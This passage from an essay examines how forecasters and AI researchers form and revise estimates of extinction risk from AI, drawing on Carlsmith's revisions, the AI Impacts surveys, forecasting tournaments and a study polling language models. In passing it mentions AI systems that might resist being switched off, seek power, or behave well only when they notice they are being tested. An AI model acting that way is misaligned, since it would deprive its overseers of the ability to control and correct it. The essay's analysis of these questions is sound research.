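| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith called the number "highly-unstable" and warned that multiplying many steps can make the result artificially low, since people are reluctant to give any single step a very high probability. He also wrote that the people he talked to most about AI were heavily selected for being worried about it, and that he had tried to allow for this but found it difficult. This selection is the kind of irrelevant influence that Vavova describes, and few people who publish an estimate mention it.

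In May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out, Carlsmith added a note saying that his estimate had gone above 10%. He explained why in an essay a year later. Soon after publishing the report, he had noticed that dividing his original 5% by the 65% in the first step gives a conditional risk of about 8%. His estimate therefore implied that, if he ever faced machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he would be about 92% confident that things would be fine, but he expected to be much more frightened than that.

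Shorter timelines can't account for the change. If he had become certain of the first of his six steps and left the rest alone, his total would have risen only to about 8%. To pass 10%, he must have raised his estimate of the danger. He allows that he may have seen some worrying evidence since 2021, but he thinks he may simply have been wrong then.

The rest of the essay generalises from this. Carlsmith had seen the same thing happen with each new model. When GPT-4 came out, for example, many people who hadn't been worried about extinction tried it and became worried. That makes sense if the model was better than they expected, but much less sense if they already thought AI would improve quickly, because they could have taken the improvement into account beforehand.

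His worked example uses GPT-6, which didn't exist yet. A person thinks there is an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". If it is, they would put the risk of catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Their estimate now should be 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 42%. But suppose that GPT-6 feels remote, and when they imagine it being scary smart, they put the risk at only 20%. Then their estimate will be 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 18%. When GPT-6 arrives and is as good as they predicted, they feel the full 50%. Because the model did what they expected, the jump shows that their earlier number was too low by their own standards, even though it will look as though GPT-6 changed their mind.

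Carlsmith thinks this happens because people can accept an argument without quite feeling that it is about the real world. He laughed when he first heard of AI risk, in 2013. Even after he took it seriously, he couldn't picture it. When he asked someone at the Oxford institute where he worked how the AI would kill people, the answer was "whirling knives". He compares this to young men who go to war knowing the trenches will be unpleasant and are still shocked by them. In April 2023 he saw a paper in which researchers had put 25 AI characters in a small simulated town, and he felt more inclined to believe that he lives in a simulation. A year earlier, he would have said such a paper was very likely to appear, so it should have hardly changed his view.

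Carlsmith's solution, the most debatable part of the essay, is to trust the later reaction more and adopt it early. The mathematics shows that 20% in advance and 50% on the day are inconsistent, but not which is mistaken. Carlsmith himself gives the example of someone with a fear of flying, who knows they will think a crash much more likely once they are on the plane but shouldn't adopt that estimate in advance. He calls the choice a judgment call and sides with his later self, who will have seen more. A sceptic could reply that someone facing a startling new machine is in a poor position to estimate anything.

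Someone who will probably be more worried later doesn't always have reason to be more worried now. Carlsmith gives an example he credits to Katja Grace. A man in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and a 10% chance that the waterfall, if it exists, is big enough to kill him. His risk of dying is therefore 8%. If there is no waterfall, he will see a sign saying so after the first mile. There is an 80% chance that he sees no sign and his risk rises to 10%, and a 20% chance that he sees the sign and his risk falls to zero. Weighted by probability, the average is still 8%, so he has no reason to raise his estimate now.

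Someone may already think that superintelligence is probably coming and probably survivable. Each impressive model is further evidence that it is coming, so their estimate of extinction risk should rise slightly, say from 8% to 10%. A jump to 50% would need evidence about how dangerous superintelligence would be.

Under the averaging rule, an estimate can't have more than a 50% chance of doubling or more than a 10% chance of rising tenfold, because otherwise the average of the possible later estimates would be higher than the present one. Anyone with a very low estimate should therefore be very confident that they will never find good reason to hold a high one. The philosopher David Thorstad once put the risk at 0.00002%, or one in five million. To be consistent, anyone who holds that figure must think there is at most a one in 50,000 chance that they will ever see good reason to raise it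 to 1%. (Thorstad has since called the figure too generous, and doubts that estimating the risk makes sense at all.) Likewise, someone who is 99.99% sure of doom should think it at most 1% likely that their estimate will ever fall to 99%.

Carlsmith doesn't want people to use this as a trap. If asked for the probability that the next president will be a potato, most people will make up a tiny number, and a moment later they might make up another that is a billion times larger. The change doesn't mean they learned something or reasoned badly, because they never had a precise number. He would rather people admit an old mistake than keep a bad estimate to look consistent.

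In late 2025 Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he wrote that the technology such companies are building has a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's future. This doesn't show that his estimate had risen, because his 2022 figure of "above 10%" was already in double digits and covered only power-seeking AI before 2070. He did say that he had become more pessimistic, because he had spent much of the year writing out the most promising safety plan he could think of and had found it nowhere near good enough.

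Carlsmith's 2022 revision, like Garfinkel's, came mainly from rethinking rather than from anything an AI system had done. Someone who saw only the dates might have attributed it to a model released that spring.

### A test that needs many series

Carlsmith could find his mistake because he knew how he had reached his estimate. Outsiders usually see only a list of dated estimates. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) presents a test for such lists that works even if nobody knows what evidence the person saw. It is based on the idea that people who change their minds a lot should, on average, end up more certain.

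They measure two things. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a belief. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the probability the person gives. It is highest at 50%, where it equals 0.25, and zero at 0% and 100%. If a person goes from p to q in one step, some algebra gives:

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

The left side is the movement minus the reduction in uncertainty. On the right, 2p − 1 is fixed before the new evidence arrives, and q equals p on average, by conservation of expected evidence. Both sides therefore average zero, whether for one step or for any number added together. So if a person follows Bayes' rule and starts with a belief that matches the true odds, their expected movement equals their expected reduction in uncertainty.

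Suppose somebody's published extinction-risk estimates are 5%, 20%, 10% and 30%.

| Step | Movement | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 5% to 20% | 0.0225 | −0.1125 |
| 20% to 10% | 0.0100 | 0.0700 |
| 10% to 30% | 0.0400 | −0.1200 |
| Total | 0.0725 | −0.1625 |

The person has changed their mind three times and is less certain at 30% than they were at 5%, so the reduction in uncertainty is negative. Movement exceeds that reduction by 0.235, which looks like a clear failure.

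A single mismatch between how far a belief moves and how much uncertainty falls doesn't show faulty reasoning, because the two have to match only on average. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of a person who watches two coin tosses and wants to know if both will be heads. She starts at 25%. Half the time the first coin comes up heads and she moves to 50%, so her uncertainty rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. She has reasoned correctly but would fail the test at that point. The other half of the time, she drops to zero and no uncertainty remains. Averaged over both outcomes, the movement in her belief equals the reduction in her uncertainty.

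The series above isn't very unusual. By the averaging rule, a person at 5% can have up to a one in six chance of reaching 30%. Augenblick and Rabin also derive a limit on total movement. For someone who starts at 5%, it implies that movement of 0.95 or more should happen at most 5% of the time, and the movement in this series totals only 0.0725.

An unchanging estimate is even harder to fault. The paper gives the example of an election that a candidate will lose if he makes a single gaffe. As long as he makes none, an observer's belief that he will win rises by a tiny amount each day, and the total movement stays close to zero. Similarly, someone who has said 95% for ten years may have ignored all the evidence or may have seen nothing that should move them much, and we can't tell which from their estimates alone.

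As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin suggest using the test only when the total movement in the data is at least 3. That would take about forty series like the one above, each about a different question. Asking forty researchers about extinction wouldn't do, since they are all watching the same events. If AI really were turning out to be more dangerous than people thought, forty sensible researchers could all move from 5% to 30% together, and all forty would seem to fail the test. It would be better to collect one researcher's forecasts on dozens of unrelated questions that have since been settled, but that would test the researcher's general habits, and someone who revises forecasts well on elections might still do it badly on extinction.

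When the two economists applied the test to more than 3,000 forecasters and nearly 300 geopolitical questions, they found that the forecasters' beliefs moved about 20% more than their uncertainty fell. Overreacting to news or forgetting older evidence can cause too much movement, while favoring what one already believes can cause too little. Random noise in people's answers also adds movement, but the economists calculate that it would have to be implausibly large to explain the whole 20%.

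Passing the test is only weak evidence that a belief is true. A person who never sees half of the evidence can pass, and so can a person who applies Bayes' rule correctly to a mistaken picture of the world. Critics who call someone's fear of AI a prior conviction have something very close to the second case in mind.

### Signs to look for

People don't have a large set of settled questions about human extinction to test their judgment against, so they have to rely on rougher signs of whether someone is responding to evidence. These signs apply to sceptics as much as to those who are worried.

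Signs of prior conviction:

- The estimate doesn't move after events that the person had said would matter. They may have expected those events so confidently that they had already allowed for them.
- The person reads opposite results as support for the same conclusion. Sometimes the results differ in another way too, as when a model behaves well but has noticed that it is being tested.
- The total rises and falls with the timeline while the conditional risk stays where it was years ago. There may have been little good evidence about the conditional risk, in which case leaving it alone is correct.
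- The person can't name anything that would change their mind by much. Some people are just bad at inventing hypothetical evidence, and others can produce an example that they know will never happen.

Signs of revision:

- The person wrote down in advance what a result would do to their estimate, and then moved by about that much. They may have picked a result they were nearly sure of, or a likelihood ratio that nobody else would accept.
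- The estimate has gone down as well as up. Moods and careless rounding can do this too.
- The estimate jumps just after a new model comes out. If the model was about as good as the person expected, the jump probably corrects an old mistake, or they may have caught the alarm from their friends.
- The person says they were wrong and explains why. The explanation may turn out to be a better argument and not an event, as it was for Garfinkel, and then the revision is real but doesn't support the evidence thesis.

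## Surveys of AI researchers

AI researchers were answering survey questions about human-level AI years before ChatGPT came out. If language models changed the profession's overall view of extinction risk, answers from before and after should differ.

### The AI Impacts series

The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, where Katja Grace has led four. Her team writes to every author it can reach who has published in leading AI conferences and journals, pays them to respond, and keeps almost all the questions the same from one survey to the next. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the invitation does not mention risk.

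Grace's team defines "high-level machine intelligence" as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents estimate when it will arrive and, assuming it will exist at some point, how likely its long-run effect is to be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Since 2022 they have also answered a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Some get a general version about future AI advances, and others get one about human inability to control AI. A version added in 2023 limits the period to 100 years.

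| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by | Median, "extremely bad" | Median, extinction or disempowerment | Spread of risk answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352, two venues | 21% | 2061 | 5% | no question | — |
| 2022 | 738, two venues | 17% | 2060 | 5% | 5% general, 10% loss of control | 48% gave "extremely bad" at least 10% |
| 2023 | 2,778, six venues | 15% | 2047 | 5% | 5% general, 10% loss of control, 5% within 100 years | middle 90% of general answers ran from 0% to 70% |
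| 2024 | 1,580 | — | — | — | — | over half gave extinction or disempowerment at least 10% |

The 2024 results came out only in September 2026, and Alexander's summary of them gives no response rate or median date.

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Researchers' forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years closer, but their median risk estimate didn't change. In the two-factor split, this is a shorter timeline with the same conditional risk. The "extremely bad" question assumes that the machines will exist, so a shorter timeline has no direct effect on the answer. The general question has no deadline, so the date also hardly matters for anyone who already expected the machines to arrive eventually.

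The median researcher's estimate of 5% can't have started as a reaction to chatbots, because it was already 5% in 2016. Few of these researchers belong to the community that is supposed to have taught them the belief, which weakens the support that the early date seems to give the prior-conviction thesis. In 2023, only 10.3% said that the social impact of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest. Among those who had given it little or very little thought, the median was also 5%.

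Someone who can't remember thinking about a subject has no old conviction about it, and hasn't weighed the evidence either. Many respondents may just write 5% to mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". The figure isn't very stable. In a similar survey from late 2019, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), the median for "extremely bad" was 2%. That survey's definition of human-level machines was easier to meet, which might explain some of the difference.

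Zhang and colleagues also found that researchers can change their minds about particular abilities without changing their overall timeline. In 2016 the researchers had expected an AI to write a *New York Times* bestseller by 2059. The 2019 group said 2034, perhaps because language models had improved. Yet the date for human-level machines went from 2058 to 2060. (The 2058 is the 2016 survey's 2061, recalculated with a different method.)

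### Why this isn't a clean before-and-after test

Grace's team surveyed different people each time. In 2023 it recruited from six publication venues instead of two, including two conferences that cover a wider range of AI topics. The field was also growing quickly, so the later samples include people who took up AI because of language models. The median could therefore stay at 5% even if every veteran's level of concern changed, because less worried newcomers could offset a rise and more worried newcomers could offset a fall.

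Small differences in wording greatly affect researchers' forecasts. Grace's team also asked when machines could fully automate every occupation. Machines that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the two dates should be close, but the 2023 forecasts were 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for full automation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites this 69-year gap as an example of how strongly framing affects expert surveys. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast for full automation moved 48 years earlier, while the one for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier. Researchers probably did expect AI sooner, since both dates moved in the same direction, but it is hard to say how much sooner.

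The dates also depend on how analysts process the answers. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that an analyst then has to fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, and that both steps involve judgment. The usual choice of curve implies that the machines will certainly arrive eventually, which some respondents may not believe.

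The risk answers also depend on how the question is worded. The median was 10% for extinction through loss of control of AI and 5% for extinction from AI of any kind. These medians are inconsistent, because losing control is only one way in which AI could cause extinction and so can't be the more probable of the two. No individual contradicted themselves, since different people answered each version. Adding a phrase about control changed the median more than seven years of AI progress did.

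People also tend to answer in round numbers, so a few changed answers can shift the median sharply. Suppose 52 of 100 researchers say 5% and 48 say 10%. The median is 5%. If three people switch from 5% to 10%, the median doubles to 10%. If instead the 48 who said 10% all switch to 60%, the median stays at 5%.

This makes the 2024 result hard to interpret. If over half of the respondents gave at least 10%, the median was at least 10%, which looks like a doubling since 2023. The increase may be real, but the phrase Alexander quotes appears in every version of the extinction question, and the version about control already had a median of 10% in 2022. Comparing the years requires the 2024 median for each version.

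Some people doubt that researchers who answer 5% literally mean a 5% chance of extinction. In a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, one group first read examples of very unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their extinction probabilities were nearly a million times lower than other participants'. AI Impacts replies that a researcher who meant 0.0001% would probably round it to 0% or 1%. That seems right for the AI researchers, but it doesn't show that they estimated the 5% carefully.

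The people who respond may also differ from those who don't. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported criticism of the questions and of the survey's links to effective altruism. Self-selection can have a large effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard event on the subject answered a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. Before the event began, their median answer was in the 40–60% range. The wording was slightly different and AI had advanced since 2023, but most of the gap between the audience's median and the survey's probably comes from who attends such an event.

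AI Impacts has a good answer to the charge that worried respondents produced its median risk estimate, since the median is the same without them. About 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 also reached the end, so few people can have quit because the survey mentioned extinction. Some bias remains, but part of it lowers the risk estimates, contrary to what critics would expect, because researchers who took their first degree in Asia responded less often than average and gave higher estimates.

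More recent surveys don't extend the series because they measured other things. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks to have a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if nothing changes, but a loss of $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the researchers in another survey want to slow or stop frontier AI development, but a researcher could want that whether they put the chance of extinction at 1% or 50%.

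### Comparing groups of experts

Comparing groups at one moment is a more direct test of whether a community influences its members' beliefs than following the average over time. For the paper *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013: people at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, people at two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence, members of a Greek association of published AI researchers, and the 100 most cited authors in AI.

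| Group | Respondents | Median year for a 50% chance of human-level AI | Average probability of an "extremely bad" outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 43 | 2048 | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 72 | 2040 | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 | 2050 | 6% |
| 100 most cited authors | 29 | 2050 | 8% |

The AGI group's risk figure was three times that of the most cited authors. These answers date from 2013, before ChatGPT, so the gap between people close to the superintelligence debate and people far from it is older than the evidence now in dispute. This is some of the best survey evidence for the view that earlier beliefs shaped today's extinction-risk claims, although the groups were small and only a tenth of the Greek association replied.

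The philosophy and theory group fits the pattern less well. Müller and Bostrom describe its members as often critical of big claims about easy progress in AI, and one of the main speakers at the conference was a Dreyfus, a family name long associated with doubts about AI. The group still put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 18%. Perhaps people who work on theory worry more, whatever the theory. The table also covers only one point in time, so it can't show whether people took on their group's beliefs or joined because they already held them.

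Other comparisons concern only timelines. For a 2012 paper, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected dated predictions of human-level AI and found little difference between those of experts and non-experts. When AI Impacts later sorted such predictions by group, people working specifically on AGI tended to expect it earlier than other AI researchers did. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports the same pattern in a survey conducted at conferences in the summer of 2018. The 45 respondents at a conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates than the 119 at two general AI conferences. This pattern is evidence of selection at least as much as of influence, since few people who expect AGI to take 200 years would devote a career to it.

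*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examines how well experts know the arguments. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of machine learning papers, and 111 replied. They rated their familiarity with certain terms and their agreement with nine statements about AI. Of the respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the usual name for the classic argument's premise about power and self-preservation. The least concerned respondents were the least familiar with such terms.

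Field found two clusters of belief: some people see AI as a tool that its owners can always switch off, while others expect future AI to be an agent that may resist. On a scale from 1 to 5, safety researchers' agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated averaged 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. The groups differed much less on whether advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control, where safety researchers averaged 3.71, academics 3.35 and people in industry 3.36. On average, academics and people in industry leaned slightly towards accepting this central premise of the classic argument for AI risk, but also towards thinking the risks are overstated.

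The safety researchers' averages should be read with caution because they seem to come from only seven people. The paper's percentages imply about ten safety researchers, but every one of their averages is a multiple of one-seventh. Most of the safety researchers in the sample also came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, to which Field belonged.

Field thinks the link between familiarity and concern shows that communication about AI safety should begin with the basic concepts. That makes sense if learning the arguments persuades people, but people who already worry about AI may also read more about it and pick up the vocabulary. A fellowship could also teach people the vocabulary and make them worried, without either causing the other. Not knowing a term is also hard to interpret, because the term may name a real danger, as "sepsis" does, or belong to a theory that experts can safely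 ignore, as the astrological term "trine" does for astronomers.

An experiment can separate these possibilities. Field randomly assigned each respondent to read either one of three warnings about technology or a news article that didn't mention extinction, and then had them rate the statements again. Random assignment meant that people's tendency to seek out or avoid such arguments didn't determine which passage they read. But with 111 people divided among four passages, each group had fewer than thirty members, so only a large effect would be detectable.

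The link looks weak in the AI Impacts survey, which has a much larger sample. Respondents who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave risk estimates similar to everyone else's, or somewhat higher. Thinking about the subject is different from knowing the AI safety community's terms, and Field's questions may partly measure who has spent time around people in that community.

### Asking the language models

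In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026), Kauk asked 241 language models the general extinction question from the 2023 survey, word for word. The models came from 33 developers and had no web access. Kauk ran each one five times at every available reasoning setting.

| | 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | 241 language models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
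| Median | 5% | 10% |
| Mean | 16.2% | 10.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 0% to 70% | 3.5% to 15.8% |

Newer models' estimates were closer together but no higher. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates. For a typical model, the estimate rose from 7.0% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. Longer reasoning hardly changed the estimates, though it raised the upper end of the range that models gave. When Kauk asked models to pick the most likely cause from a list of four, 88% of answers were loss of control over AI.

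Kauk concludes that the figure is unlikely to be an independent judgment. It plausibly reflects an average of what people have written, adjusted by how developers train their models. Of the explanations, 18% mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk warns that chatbots may therefore convey a consensus that doesn't exist among humans. The paper leaves open whether the more capable models' higher figures rest partly on knowledge of their own abilities. Kauk suggests testing this by leaving published estimates out of a model's training data.

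The result also bears on people's estimates, though Kauk doesn't discuss this. If a system can produce an estimate of 10% from existing text, without running an experiment or observing an AI escape, a person who has read the same text can too. A newcomer's estimate of 10% therefore adds little support to Hubinger's 10%, unless the newcomer can explain where the number came from.

Language models repeat well-founded figures, such as the boiling point of water, as well as baseless ones, so their repeating the 10% figure is no evidence of which kind it is. But the repetition does create a problem for later surveys, because researchers who ask a chatbot about AI risk could give its 10% as their own answer, and the chatbot's developers could then train new models on the results.

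### Asking the same people twice

A panel survey, which asks the same people the same questions repeatedly, would deal with several of these problems. Newcomers couldn't shift the average, and the organisers could see whether people's views had changed in opposite directions even if the median stayed the same. If the organisers recorded familiarity with safety arguments at the start, they could also see whether people learned the arguments before or after they became worried.

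Zhang and colleagues wrote again to all 352 respondents from the 2016 survey and could match 49 people's answers across the two surveys. Over three years, this group's forecast for human-level AI moved from 2062 to 2076, while newly contacted researchers gave nearly the same date as the whole 2016 sample. With so few people, the change could be due to chance. They didn't track individuals' risk estimates, and they finished before the first chatbots built on large language models became popular.

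The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a larger panel, regularly questioning AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 experts and superforecasters rated how important AI will be by 2040, nine months after first answering the same question. On a scale where electricity is 8 and agriculture is 9, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. About three quarters of the participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer. However, the scale measures only importance, so someone could give AI a high rating whether they expected its effects to be very good or very bad.

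In May and June 2026, the institute asked the panel how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period, which is far short of extinction. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the answers. The median expert gave such a catastrophe a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and 10% if progress is rapid. The report includes no earlier answers for comparison.

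Each of these answers assumes a particular pace of progress, so a later change couldn't come simply from experts expecting AI sooner. If the same experts answer again after another summer of break-ins and raise their estimate from 10% to 20%, they will have changed their minds about how dangerous rapid progress is. Their written reasons might show whether the break-ins caused the change.

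## Forecasting tournaments and structured disagreements

In June 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute began its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which drew 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. The Institute asked them to spend months on questions about extinction, argue with others who disagreed, and record their estimates as they went. Forecasting stopped on October 31, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Language models already existed, but the forecasts still record what these people believed before most of the public had heard of such models.

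### Four months of argument

The tournament had four stages. Participants first worked alone, giving a probability and their reasons for each question. They then discussed the questions in teams of only superforecasters or only experts. In the third stage, the organisers combined the two groups into mixed teams, and in the fourth, each team read another team's arguments. Participants could revise their forecasts throughout.

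Organisers can reward accuracy on questions that will soon have answers, but they cannot reward a correct prediction of human extinction. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had warned that tournaments are poorly suited to this subject because feedback comes slowly and it is hard to find early events that can serve as proxies for distant ones. For questions about years after 2030, the tournament therefore used "reciprocal scoring". Each participant gave a probability and predicted what other superforecasters and experts would say, and those who predicted these answers most accurately scored highest. The organisers also gave prizes for good written rationales.

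| Median estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of people within five years: superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| The same event: AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction: superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| The same event: AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The tournament counted a population below 5,000 as extinction. The 3% figure comes from only 29 people, because most of the 89 experts worked on other threats. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, but that AI was more likely to cause extinction. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among the threats, both groups gave AI the largest share.

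The participants with the best reciprocal scores were less worried than the rest. Among the top fifth, the median forecast for extinction by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI experts. This is weak evidence that the risk is low. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, points out that superforecasters scored better because they were good at predicting other superforecasters, and that the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small social circle and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

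Months of discussion hardly changed either side's views. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that this is puzzling if participants were weighing evidence as Bayes' rule requires, but less so if people seek confirmation of what they already think when they are unlikely to be proved wrong soon. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

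The overestimate suggests that these participants were used to like-minded company. The extreme long-range forecasts are harder to interpret, because anyone who accepts the classic argument expects little to go wrong until AI is very powerful. They would give unremarkable forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100 even if they had reasoned perfectly. The superforecasters didn't change their forecasts either, and they faced the same lack of feedback.

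According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, tournament participants who gave higher risk estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for pandemics and nuclear war. This may be partly because some expected AI to help people make weapons. But part of the gap between the groups probably comes from a general sense of how fragile the world is, which people had formed before they considered AI.

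The experts' 3% also can't be taken as the view of AI experts in general, because of who was recruited and who stayed. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A commenter on the announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suggested that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. The 3% is still close to the 5% that the AI Impacts surveys found among thousands of researchers.

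Several participants also blamed the format. One recalled being on a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and waiting more than a week for replies, by which time they had forgotten the details. Another wanted calls instead of comment threads. A third wondered if strong team identities had made people stubborn. Better conversations might have changed more minds, which limits what can be concluded from the lack of movement.

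### What the participants thought would follow from faster AI

In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk of extinction if AGI arrives by 2070. This is close to asking for the conditional risk.

| Median extinction estimate | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2100, with no assumption about AGI | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

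(The top row differs from the tournament's figures because not everyone answered the survey.)

Both groups' estimates rose when they assumed AGI, but the experts' figure was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times. Different AGI timelines therefore explain only a small part of the disagreement. The gap shrinks much more when the deadline moves to 2200. Many superforecasters seem to have thought AI could cause extinction but would take much longer to do it.

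These answers also imply that if faster progress made the median superforecaster certain that AGI would arrive by 2070, their risk estimate should rise from 0.225% to about 1%. A much larger jump would mean that they had also changed their mind about the danger, or that, like Carlsmith, they had failed to anticipate how they would feel.

### The first results

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and AI had progressed faster than either group expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities the two groups had given to what happened.

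| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The median superforecaster had expected an AI to win olympiad gold in 2035, and the median expert in 2030.

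The two groups' forecasts can be treated as rival theories of AI progress. The olympiad result alone favours the experts' theory by a likelihood ratio of 8.6 to 2.3, or nearly four. If the four results were independent, their ratios would multiply to about 65. But language models improving faster than expected could explain all four, so the combined ratio is probably much closer to four than to 65. The ratio also compares only theories of progress, and a person who holds either one could assign a high or a low conditional risk.

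Forecasters had made this mistake before. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, the former Stanford student from the 2013 conversation, ran a contest in which superforecasters predicted AI scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that they underestimated progress, and that forecasters did so again in the follow-up contest for 2023. AI experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did in these contests, the reverse of the tournament's result. The tournament alone therefore doesn't establish that experts are generally better at predicting AI.

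The tournament's climate questions give another reason for caution. Specialists in both AI and climate expected their own technology to advance faster than the superforecasters did, but only the AI specialists were closer to the truth than the superforecasters. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and climate experts expected 0.60 million. The real figure was 0.01 million. The climate experts also expected a lower price for hydrogen made with renewable electricity than the superforecasters did, but it stayed more expensive than either group predicted.

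Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did no better than a simple program that extended the current trend, or one that assumed nothing would change. The institute compared each participant's accuracy with their estimates of long-term risks and found correlations close to zero. The tournament therefore doesn't support the argument that good forecasters aren't worried, or the argument that worried people's extinction-risk estimates are more credible because they made better guesses about AI.

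A score that mixes hydrogen prices with olympiad medals may hide a connection that exists only for AI questions. Some good forecasters outside the tournament also worry more. One commenter on the original announcement noted that the forecasting group Samotsvety and the prediction site Metaculus had both done well in Scott Alexander's contests, and that both put the risk from AI higher than the average superforecaster did. The commenter admitted that this was a tiny sample, and that they might have noticed it more easily because they shared the higher estimates.

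### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

After reading the tournament's results, some critics guessed that superforecasters had never properly understood the arguments for AI risk. The institute tested this with a smaller group in April and May 2023, just after OpenAI released GPT-4. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together eleven people who thought an AI catastrophe unlikely and eleven who thought it a serious possibility.

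The eleven sceptics came from the earlier tournament, where each had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1%. Nine were superforecasters. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended many of the worried participants, and the researchers found others among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI. The researchers chose participants because they disagreed, so the size of the gap between the two groups doesn't show how divided experts are. The researchers wanted to know whether the gap would close and what might close it.

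This time the participants talked to each other. Every two weeks, each had a call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. Sceptics also read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this could be the most important century, and questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

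At the start, the median worried participant gave a 25% chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, a term that covered extinction and a collapse from which humanity wouldn't recover for at least a million years. The median sceptic gave 0.10%. By the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%.

Few of those changes came from the other side's arguments. Six worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because politicians and the public had begun responding to AI since GPT-4. One of the three lowered their estimate from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown now seemed more achievable. These three were responding to evidence about how society was reacting to AI, rather than about how AI behaves. Their estimates fell at a time when a powerful new model might have been expected to raise them.

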